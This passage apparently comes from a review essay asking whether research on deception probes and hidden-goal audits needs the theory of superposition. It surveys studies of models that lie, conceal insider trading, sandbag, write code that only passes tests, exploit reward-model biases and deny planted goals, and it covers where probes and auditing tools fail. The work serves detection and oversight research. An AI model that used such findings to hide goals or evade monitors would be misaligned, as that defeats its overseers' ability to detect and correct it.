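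The post never mentions superposition. It mentions dictionary learning only as future work, noting that classifiers based on its features might be more robust and easier to interpret. Probing the residual stream also made an accidental discovery of superposition less likely, because the residual stream has no neurons whose mixed meanings might have puzzled someone inspecting the probe's weights.

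### Deception that nobody trained into the model

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic deception. They examined Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, in situations where it behaves deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. They trained their probes on two simpler datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to short role-playing scenarios.

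The probe's AUROC on the test sets was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called such probes promising for monitoring but judged their current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

Even a 1% false alarm rate is a serious problem when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 97 of them also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

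This design does not depend on superposition, and the abstract does not mention it. The probes only needed examples of honest and deceptive responses that were similar enough to the test cases. A researcher who wanted fewer errors could reasonably have started by collecting more and better examples, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did on a much larger scale.

### A larger collection of falsehoods

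Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. This let them avoid the difficult question of what a model intends. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Nearly all of the transcripts contain enough information to establish whether a statement is false. They estimated that fewer than 1% of the labels were wrong.

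They made about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question to an existing example. For instance, after the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user might ask whether that answer was accurate, and the assistant replies yes or no. All four combinations of answer and reply occur, so a probe can't get the label right just by detecting that the first answer was false. To test a probe, they often added a similar question with each of the two possible replies and used the difference between the probe's scores on the two versions.

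The probes were compared with language models that monitored the same agents by reading their actions. In two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, agents had an ordinary task, and some were also told to carry out a hidden one. In other tests, nobody could recognise the lie from the text alone. For example, two models might deny having a goal in the same words, though only one had it.

| Test | What the probe had to distinguish | AUROC |
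|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Steps towards a hidden task and other steps | 0.987 (best text monitor: 0.977) |
| BashArena | The same, with a different set of tasks | 0.980 (best text monitor: 0.976) |
| Political questions | False and truthful answers by models developed in China | At least 0.98, except for the smallest model |
| Hidden goals, five of eight models | False denials of a real goal and true denials of others | 0.904 to 0.997 |
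| Hidden goals, two models trained on goals related to gender | The same | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| Hidden goals, a model trained to do badly at mathematics | The same | 0.63 |

The advantage of probes over text monitors is larger when few false alarms are allowed. On Qwen3.5-397B, one of the largest models the researchers tested, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after an agent began its hidden task than a text monitor did, with both allowed 1% false alarms. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

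Their explanation for the model that did badly at mathematics is that it may not have believed it had the hidden goal in that context. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Another model had learned to promote a fictional company only to business customers. The probe detected its denials to those customers almost perfectly and rarely flagged the same denials to customers of the free version. In both cases the explanation concerns what the model believes, not how many features share a layer.

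Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe. The simplest averaged linear probes from six layers. The second used small neural networks on the same activations. The other two, a probe based on correlations and a small transformer, read many tokens and combined the layers. On Qwen3.5-397B, the linear probes had about 25,000 adjustable numbers in total and the transformer had over seven million. The difference in size had little effect on the results on SHADE-Arena. For the larger models, the four kinds scored within 0.05 of one another, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89, the small neural networks 0.94 and the two probes that read many tokens 0.98.

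This gap could be a sign of superposition, because a non-linear probe can suppress interference that a weighted sum can't remove. It could also mean that Kimi K3 represents some falsehoods non-linearly, or that the evidence is spread over several tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the model's earlier reasoning stays in its context, and found that it did not. They did not settle on another cause, and recommended using one of the two probes that read many tokens. A researcher who only wants to detect lies can follow that recommendation without explaining the gap.

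The researchers cite studies suggesting that models represent different kinds of deception differently, or along many directions at once, which gave them a reason to expect that a single linear probe might be too simple. This is a different idea from superposition, because a property that takes up ten directions could have ten dimensions to itself in a layer with room for everything. The study's main text and its description of the probes do not mention superposition, and neither the data nor the probes rely on it.

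As with the sleeper agents, many of the test cases may be easier to detect than deception that arises on its own. The agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena were explicitly told to pursue the hidden task, and all eight models with hidden goals had been trained to pursue and deny them. For the hidden goals, a simple baseline was to ask each model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies. Its median AUROC was 0.913, slightly higher than the transformer probe's 0.908. When a lie is this easy to detect from the model's own probabilities, the test is weak evidence of how well a probe would detect a faint signal in a layer that represents many other features.

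### Deception researchers who already knew

The people who built these probes didn't have to discover superposition, because they could read about it and some had worked on it. Nicholas Schiefer co-wrote both the toy-model paper and the post on sleeper agents. Gurnee and colleagues thank Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, two of the four people who wrote the 2025 study of strategic deception, for discussions about sparse probing.

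We therefore can't infer from these studies that deception researchers would have failed to think of superposition. People who already know an idea can't discover it, and they may leave it out of a paper because it isn't relevant. The studies are better evidence on whether the task would have failed without the theory. Schiefer knew the theory as well as almost anyone, yet he and his colleagues explained their probe's success without it. However, published results may make probes look more successful than they are, because researchers are more likely to write up a probe that works.

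The earlier work on grammar is better evidence about discovery, because most of it predates the toy-model paper and many people took part. Their ordinary probes did not lead them to superposition. Those who studied individual neurons noticed the mixed meanings but had other priorities. But grammar researchers could tolerate a probe that was wrong about a few verbs, while someone who depends on a probe to catch a lying model has a much stronger reason to find out why it fails.

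## Why deception probes fail, and whether the failures point to superposition

A deception probe can score almost perfectly on examples like those in its training data and do worse than guessing on others. Someone who only wants to catch lies can ignore theory until the probe fails, but then they have to find out why before they can fix it. If superposition caused many of these failures, deception researchers would probably encounter it while investigating them.

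### Four explanations for a failing probe

A deception probe may fail because it learned a correlate of deception in the training data, such as role-play. The model may also represent different kinds of deception differently, so that a probe for one kind of lie misses another. The labels may be wrong, because it is hard to know whether a model was deceiving anyone. Or superposition may add so much interference that the probe can't detect the signal.

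| Cause of the failure | What researchers should then see |
|---|---|
| The probe learned a correlate | False alarms on honest examples that contain the correlate; training data that separates it from deception fixes the probe |
| Deception is several things | Each probe works on its own kind of lie and fails on others; specialised probes beat a general one |
| The labels are wrong | Errors cluster on doubtful examples; scores change when someone corrects the labels |
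| Superposition causes interference | Errors grow with the number of active features, shrink in wider layers, come from particular features that overlap with the probe, and persist with better data |

Better data can train a probe to avoid a few overlapping features, so the last prediction applies only to the error floor, the interference that no linear probe can cancel.

### The instruction to lie

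A common way to train a deception probe is to give a model the same true or false statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this method in Gemma 2 9B. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input covered "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". The two classes therefore differed only in the instruction.

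With a standard pair of instructions, the probe's average AUROC on ten sets of more realistic deception was 0.689. On one set the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. That set came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they believe to be false.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, statements, layers and choice of tokens. The instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. These figures partly reflect the experiment's design. Every statement appears in both classes, so its content largely cancels out, and the researchers tried many instructions but only three layers.

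They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffing and concealment. When they used the best of the resulting probes for each test set, the average score rose to 0.797 and the worst rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Some of this gain may be luck, because they picked each probe using its score on that same test set. They concluded that deception is heterogeneous and that developers should build separate probes for the kinds that worry them most.

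Their examples also suggest that the standard probe had learned a correlate of deception. It often flagged harmless fiction. In one scenario, a company spokesperson had a reason to lie but told the truth, and the probe still flagged the answer. A probe that responds to a conflict between honesty and a speaker's role would make this mistake in any layer, with or without superposition.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe on part of each test set and tested it on the rest. These probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so interference had not made the difference between honest and deceptive answers unreadable. But one set had only 54 examples, leaving about 11 for testing, and a probe trained on a single set may rely on something that correlates with deception only in that set.

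### Pirates and other changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under an instruction to answer either honestly or falsely, and the probes distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

However, 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may not have been deceptive, because the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probe detected these cases just as well. In the 4B model, its AUROC was 0.999 for them and 0.998 for confirmed false answers. The probe was therefore detecting that the model had been told to lie, whether or not it did. Kumar notes that this could be useful for detecting an intention to deceive, but that the probe may only recognise a type of prompt.

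Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a child and a poet. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.76 in the 4B model and 0.49 in the 27B model. Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the 27B probe's AUROC to 0.983 on the other four. Kumar attributes the drop entirely to narrow training data.

The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the second 27B experiment also used a different layer. A probe trained at the new layer without any of the extra styles averaged 0.921 on those four styles, compared with 0.485 at the old layer. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, and the new data added about 0.06. A linear probe on the same model could detect the signal given a suitable layer and suitable examples. Both layers have the same number of dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions alone can't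 explain why the first probe failed.

### Different kinds of lie

Probes also fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. Kumar used two more datasets, one of role-play and one from MASK. Probes trained on each dataset scored at least 0.98 on held-out examples of the same kind, but in the 27B model the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on MASK.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on other kinds of lies. A logistic probe in one layer of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B scored 0.84 when the model was trying to convince a user of something false about itself, but only 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous.

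A score of 0.13 is informative, because reversing the probe's output would give 0.87. Random interference from many unrelated features would blur the two classes and bring the score towards 0.5, so the cause must be more systematic. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of lies in opposite ways. The probe could also have learned to associate honesty with a correlate, such as refusal. In this test the lies are denials that resemble ordinary refusals, while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would get most cases backwards.

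No type of lie gave the best training data for every test, and mixing all three was never best. Moustafa and colleagues concluded that a single detector is unlikely to work everywhere, and proposed a system that chooses between specialised probes. But they used only 1,000 training examples from this collection. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a much larger and more varied collection, and got good results from one probe in most of their tests. A lack of varied training data may therefore explain part of what looks like a fundamental difference between kinds of deception.

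### Choosing which directions a probe can use

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the useful part of a failing probe. They trained the probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In tests, it scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

They first reduced the activations to 100 principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Probes trained on the test tasks themselves scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only these components, so the components still contained the information the probes needed. They then searched for the components that helped most on each task, while still fitting the probe's weights to the role-play data. Using about 15 components raised the score to 0.929 on insider trading, and using about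 14 raised it to 0.832 on underperformance. This search used labels from the test tasks, so it shows that a better probe exists but not how to find one without those labels.

To choose components without the labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the difference and rate how well it would carry over to new situations. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on underperformance. These gains were 78% and 25% of those the search had achieved. They concluded that the original probe had relied on surface features of the role-play data, while the useful components captured the contrast more abstractly.

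A failing deception probe led Yoo and Skapars to examine individual directions and ask what each responds to, much as Olah and colleagues had done with neurons. But examining principal components was unlikely to lead them to superposition, because there can't be more components than dimensions and the components are always orthogonal. A component that responded to unrelated things wouldn't be puzzling, because components describe variation in the data and needn't correspond to single features. Yoo and Skapars could improve their probe without asking how many features the layer holds.

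### Counting the directions of deception

Two experiments seem to show that models represent deception along many directions. In one, Kumar restricted probes to the first few principal components. The AUROC rose from between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model, with only the first component to above 0.90 in all four models with five. Kumar took this as decisive evidence that deception is not a single direction.

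But a linear probe that combines five components still projects the activations onto a single direction, the weighted sum of the five. The full probe, which scored at least 0.998, also uses a single direction. The experiment shows that the direction that best separates honest from deceptive answers differs from the one along which the activations vary most. The failures to transfer between datasets are better evidence that different kinds of deception have different directions.

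In the other experiment, *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Socha and colleagues, 2025), models argued for right or wrong answers to exam questions. The researchers fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart, deleted the direction it used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance, as Elazar and others had done. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger ones.

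The number of rounds can exceed the number of directions the model uses. Suppose one direction carries the whole signal, and the first probe, fitted to limited data, has a cosine of 0.85 with it. Removing the probe's direction leaves 53% of the signal's strength, which may be plenty for a second probe to detect. Later probes have a weaker signal to fit, so they are less accurate and remove less of it. Some probes may also pick up correlates, such as the style of an argument for a wrong answer.

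Even if all 100 directions were real, they would not be evidence of superposition, because 100 orthogonal directions easily fit in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

### Testing for interference

None of these experiments set out to test whether superposition caused the probes to fail. Some of their results still bear on the predictions.

**Number of active features.** The researchers did not count the features active on each response, so they couldn't check whether errors become more common as the number rises. A sparse autoencoder could estimate this number. The theory suggests that interference from unrelated features is a poor explanation for the effect of style. If all the directions are random, the standard deviation of the interference grows with the square root of the number of active features. Suppose an answer normally has 100 active features and talking like a pirate adds five.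 The standard deviation then rises by only about 2.5%, far too little to lower the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.54, as happened in the 27B model. For a drop that large, the style features would have to overlap strongly with the probe, or the probe must have learned the wrong thing.

Gemma 3 4B is 2,560 dimensions wide, and the 27B model is 5,376. With the same number of active features, interference from random directions should be 31% lower in the larger model, but its probe was much less robust to changes of style. This isn't a clean test, because the larger model may have more active features, and Kumar suggests that it also follows style instructions more faithfully.

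Boxo and colleagues found the opposite trend and named the number of dimensions as a key factor. Their probes were close to chance in the smallest models and reached 70–80% accuracy in larger ones. However, the larger models were also better at producing the deceptive arguments. A separate model classified 79% of the largest model's responses as deceptive, compared with 67% for one of the smallest. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, since probes reached about 90% accuracy on a 7B model trained for reasoning, ten percentage points more than on an ordinary 7B model.

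A better test would change only the width. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports such an experiment with image classifiers. As the number of dimensions per class rose from 0.2 to 1, the average interference fell from 0.60 to 0.12. The classifiers' accuracy rose only from 94.5% to 97.2%, so even heavy interference doesn't necessarily cause many errors. An equivalent test for deception would require training several otherwise similar language models of different widths.

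In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that each feature often interfered with only a few others. If real models are similar, a deception probe's false alarms should come from a short list of features. A researcher could test this by estimating which features are active in a false alarm, multiplying each one's strength by its overlap with the probe, and checking whether a few of them account for the score. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a similar calculation.

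Gurnee and colleagues note that in toy models, features that rarely occur together tend to share directions, because the network seldom has to represent both at once. Interference with a deception feature might therefore come from subjects that seldom accompany deception in ordinary text. Fiction and role-play cause many of the known false alarms, but they don't fit this description well, since characters in stories often lie.

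A deception probe might give false alarms on fiction because the directions for fiction and deception overlap, or because most of the deceptive training examples were fiction. To tell these apart, a researcher could make fiction equally common among the honest and deceptive examples and fit a difference-of-means probe. If fiction still raised the score, the two directions would overlap. Natarajan and colleagues noticed the false alarms on fiction but did not run this test.

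Probes made few errors with better training data, whether Kumar trained them on more styles or Natarajan and colleagues trained them on the test sets themselves, so any error floor from interference must have been low for those probes. This is the best evidence against interference as the main cause of the original failures. Overlaps may still have contributed to those failures, because a probe can learn from good training data to avoid overlaps.

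Barin-Pacela and colleagues offer evidence that interference between features can make probes fail. They generated artificial activations from known features in superposition and withheld certain combinations of features from the training data. With up to 500 features, a linear probe's accuracy on the withheld combinations was 0.83. Sparse coding reached 0.92 with directions it had learned and about 0.97 with the true directions. All the methods trained on the same combinations, so a misleading correlation in the data isn't enough to explain the difference. Superposition can therefore cause the kind of failure that deception researchers see.

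This is much less clear in language models. On eight text-classification tasks in Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and a linear probe 95.6%. None of the tasks involved deception or tested new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts, so they could not repeat their main experiment on real text.

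Moustafa and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation on deception. They trained the same probes on the activations of Gemma-2-27B and on 131,072 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the same layer. If overlapping features had been the main obstacle, separating them should have helped, but the results were about the same or slightly worse. On the easiest test, the logistic probe scored 0.67 with either input. On the hardest, it scored 0.35 with activations and 0.31 with features. This is only weak evidence against interference, because the autoencoder may not have separated the features properly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders learned substantially wrong directions in the artificial data. A probe that had learned a correlate of deception would also fail with either input.

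### Examples that nobody can label with confidence

Researchers can't fully test any of these explanations without reliable examples of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that no such examples yet exist for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

One difficulty is telling strategic deception from habit. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning them, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been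 hiding its reasons, or have picked up a habit of using harsher words for some applicants.

Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer as fiction, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before he lied. When the researchers asked it what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. Like an actor speaking a false line, the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Five of the ten test sets that Natarajan and colleagues used came from MASK, including the one with the score of 0.374, so some of the probe's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

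A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, when Gemini was playing one of the MASK characters, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was not lying when it said so, and a deception probe should not flag the statement.

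Random labelling mistakes can't explain the pattern of results. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.95, yet probes trained on the test sets reached 0.993. Any widespread errors must therefore be systematic, such as counting all role-played lies as deception. A probe can learn to reproduce such errors, and its high score would then be misleading too.

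Researchers have partial solutions. They can look for knowing falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive, but then any deception the model doesn't write down is labeled honest, and a probe might learn to detect only the written plans. They can also train a false belief into a model and teach it to hide that belief, but then they can no longer check whether the training worked by asking the model. Agents offer better evidence because their actions may contradict what they say, although those actions may also have more innocent explanations. All these problems would remain in a layer with a separate dimension for every feature.

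### Whether checking a probe requires understanding the model

Probes seem to let researchers use a model's internals without understanding them in detail, but arguably they only postpone the need for that understanding until someone has to check that the probe works. If a model hides its intentions well, researchers can't tell from its outputs which responses are deceptive. If they instruct a model to lie, the probe may detect the instruction rather than the deception. If they train a model to deceive, they have to show that it misbehaves for the reason they intended. They also need harmless models for comparison, whose answers may differ in length or style. Each of these checks may require understanding the model's internals.

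The argument applies mainly to hidden intentions. A developer who uses a probe to block dangerous actions can often judge from the actions whether the probe was right. Even for intentions, careful experiments on behaviour may be enough. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly, for instance by altering what the model believes, and seeing whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were acting strategically. Detailed study of the internals also depends partly on behaviour, since researchers usually name the features of a sparse autoencoder by looking at the text that activates them.

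If researchers did need to understand the internals, they would first have to find out whether deception has a consistent internal cause. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may have no internal feature for that attack, because it chooses each move by a separate search through possible positions. If a model's lies arose in a similar way, a probe would have no deception feature to detect, regardless of how many other features shared the layer.

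Shi and colleagues point out that a model may not use what a probe reads. Superposition becomes relevant when researchers test whether it does. The natural test is to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model behaves differently. But the change also affects any features that overlap with that direction, and those features may have caused the difference in behaviour. Researchers who saw unexpected side effects would have a reason to ask what else the direction represents, although they could also just protect the properties they wanted to keep, as Feder and others did.

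## Searching for hidden goals that nobody has named

A developer who suspects that a model has a hidden goal but doesn't know what it is can't build a probe for it, because that would require responses labeled by whether they serve the goal. The search has to start from whatever the network contains, so this task gives deception researchers their best reason to care how many features a layer holds and how to separate them.

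If a model denies having a hidden goal, a general lie detector that probes for knowing falsehoods might flag the denial, but it wouldn't reveal the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues could ask about the right goals because they knew which ones each model had learned. An auditor without that knowledge would have to guess goals one at a time. The probe would also probably miss any goal the model doesn't believe it has.

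### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a full list of a model's features would help show that it will never deliberately deceive anyone. Behavioural tests can't establish this, because nobody can try every input, and a probe may miss kinds of deception its builder didn't think of. If features are the basic units of the network's computation and the list is complete, researchers can check every entry, including features they wouldn't have thought to look for.

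Without superposition, there are two simple ways to make the list. If each feature has its own neuron, researchers can examine the neurons one by one. If the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, researchers can find one meaningful direction, remove it from the activations and search what is left. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Gram–Schmidt process, a standard way of constructing orthogonal directions one at a time. Each removal leaves the other features intact, so d rounds are enough to find every feature in a d-dimensional activation space.

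Neither method works on the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. Going neuron by neuron gives two entries, each a mixture of properties. Suppose a researcher instead correctly identifies the French direction as (1, 0) and removes it. This leaves only the second neuron, where a false statement has a value of 0.95 and a dog has a value of 0.59. These two properties now differ only in strength, and so do code and poems, at −0.59 and −0.95. Removing a second direction leaves nothing, with three features still unlisted.

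In a larger layer, the damage is more gradual. If feature directions are random in 8,192 dimensions, each removal takes away, on average, 1/8,192 of every other feature's original squared length. After 4,096 removals, the remaining features have lost half their squared length on average. The procedure has to stop after 8,192 rounds, even if the layer holds a million features.

Conversely, someone with a complete list of feature directions has the matrix W that compressed sensing requires, and can usually work out which features are active on a given input. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and "solving superposition" as the same problem. In an essay on its research, Anthropic described resolving superposition as the foundation for its other interpretability aims.

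Elhage and colleagues did not expect a safe model to lack deception features. A model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, as it must to follow a story about a fraud. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). To establish that, researchers would need to know both what the features are and how they connect.

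Elhage and colleagues also considered studying a model on only a narrow set of inputs. In their toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to have orthogonal directions, so researchers might find a small group of features that don't interfere and understand the model on those inputs. Elhage and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be enough, because a claim that a model never deceives anyone has to hold on all inputs.

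If features are directions and a complete list of them is possible, this is a good argument that ruling out a hidden goal requires dealing with superposition. Finding a goal is easier, because an auditor can succeed with an incomplete list, or with no list, if some trace of the goal turns up. Researchers' audits so far have tested whether auditors can find a hidden goal, not whether they can rule one out.

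### Learning all the directions at once

Since 2023, the best-known tool for listing features has been the sparse autoencoder. It learns all its directions together, so it doesn't have to remove them one by one. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths z, and then uses z to rebuild the vector:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad h' = W_d z + b_d .$$

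The columns of $W_d$ are the learned directions. Training reduces

$$|h-h'|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

where the second term penalises using many features at once. Someone, often another language model, then reads texts that strongly activate each feature and writes a short description of it.

This procedure favours common features. If a feature has strength 1 whenever it is present and appears in a fraction p of inputs, leaving it out of the dictionary adds about p to the average squared error. Omitting a feature present in one input out of ten therefore adds 10,000 times as much error as omitting one present in one out of 100,000. A hidden goal that affects behaviour only in unusual circumstances could easily be left out. The toy-model theory also predicts that networks pack rare features together, so the features that most need separating may be the hardest to learn.

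### The audit of a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a planted objective to test whether they could find a goal they had not been told about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams detected it.

The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted it. They trained the model on text that included invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor could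 easily notice odd recipes but would have more trouble finding the single motive behind dozens of such habits.

Some of the techniques Marks and others used don't require access to activations. For example, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message or continue plain text outside the chat format. The output may include information the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

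A team that knows the hidden goal can't repeat the audit, so Anthropic built automated auditors. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described several, including one that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could find the planted objective with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

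Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a newer agent and varied its tools. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. It did worse when it also had data from later stages of training, because it spent most of its time searching that data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help under any condition. The one in this experiment was trained on generic text and had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias.

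We can't tell from this how much sparse autoencoders helped the human teams in 2025. An auditor with the right data did not need them. In the later experiment, sparse autoencoders were not enough for an auditor that lacked this data.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One planted objective is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

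| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model | No | 53.2% |
| Many responses whose opening words the auditor chose | No | 51.6% |
| Reports from another auditing agent, Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Activations changed to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

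An auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts for the three most successful tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Changing activations to increase honesty did harm because models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

The sparse autoencoder tool ran 50 generic prompts through the model, listed the 50 strongest features at each token and kept the tokens whose features shared a theme. It helped little overall but a lot in one case. On a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder. The agent saw features related to regulation and asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. With each of two tools that don't need activations, it succeeded in 15 runs on this model.

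In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or change activations helped. But when the model wrote user messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had implanted it.

A plausible explanation is that the generic prompts didn't activate the relevant features. A sparse autoencoder can only detect features that are active on the inputs it receives, so an auditor still has to find an input that activates features related to the goal. Even a perfect theory of superposition wouldn't solve this. In principle, the auditor could read the descriptions of all the learned directions, active or not, but would have to recognise a hidden goal among many thousands of harmless subjects.

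The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it had. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A better auditor might have found it from the same evidence. The autoencoder was also trained on the original Llama model, not the 56 altered versions, so it may have had no direction for some of the implanted behaviours.

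The results also depended on how the researchers made the models. The average success rate across tools was highest, at 51.3%, for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and lowest, at 22.2%, for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. In the easiest group, the tools that use activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training against confession, those tools lowered the average by more than three percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a goal that arose on its own.

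### When asking the model is not enough

These tests favour methods that get a model to reveal its goal in text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often models with planted biases explicitly used the bias in their written reasoning. That frequency had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of audits done without access to activations. A model that never writes down its goal would be much harder to audit this way.

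Other audits fit this pattern. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a different audit in which access to the models' outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

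Difficult cases like this are a reason to look inside the model, but not necessarily to study superposition. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe work by Minder and others, who compared a model's activations before and after additional training. A language model could infer the subject of that training significantly more accurately from the differences than by prompting the altered model. The method needs no labels for the hidden behaviour and no list of features, but it does need a copy of the model from before the change, which an outside auditor may not have. It also may not work as well for a goal that developed gradually over the whole of training.

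### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If sparse autoencoders found the features a network really uses, we might expect them to improve probes too, especially when there are few examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model.

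Kantamneni and colleagues built each sparse autoencoder probe by choosing the features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitting a logistic regression to those. The alternative probes used the activations directly, with five methods that included logistic regression and small neural networks. In most of the comparisons, they chose the best method for each dataset on one set of examples and measured its AUROC on another. They then checked whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the available methods raised the score.

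| Condition | How they created it | Result with sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average fell slightly |
| Scarce data | As few as two examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped at random | No improvement over logistic regression |
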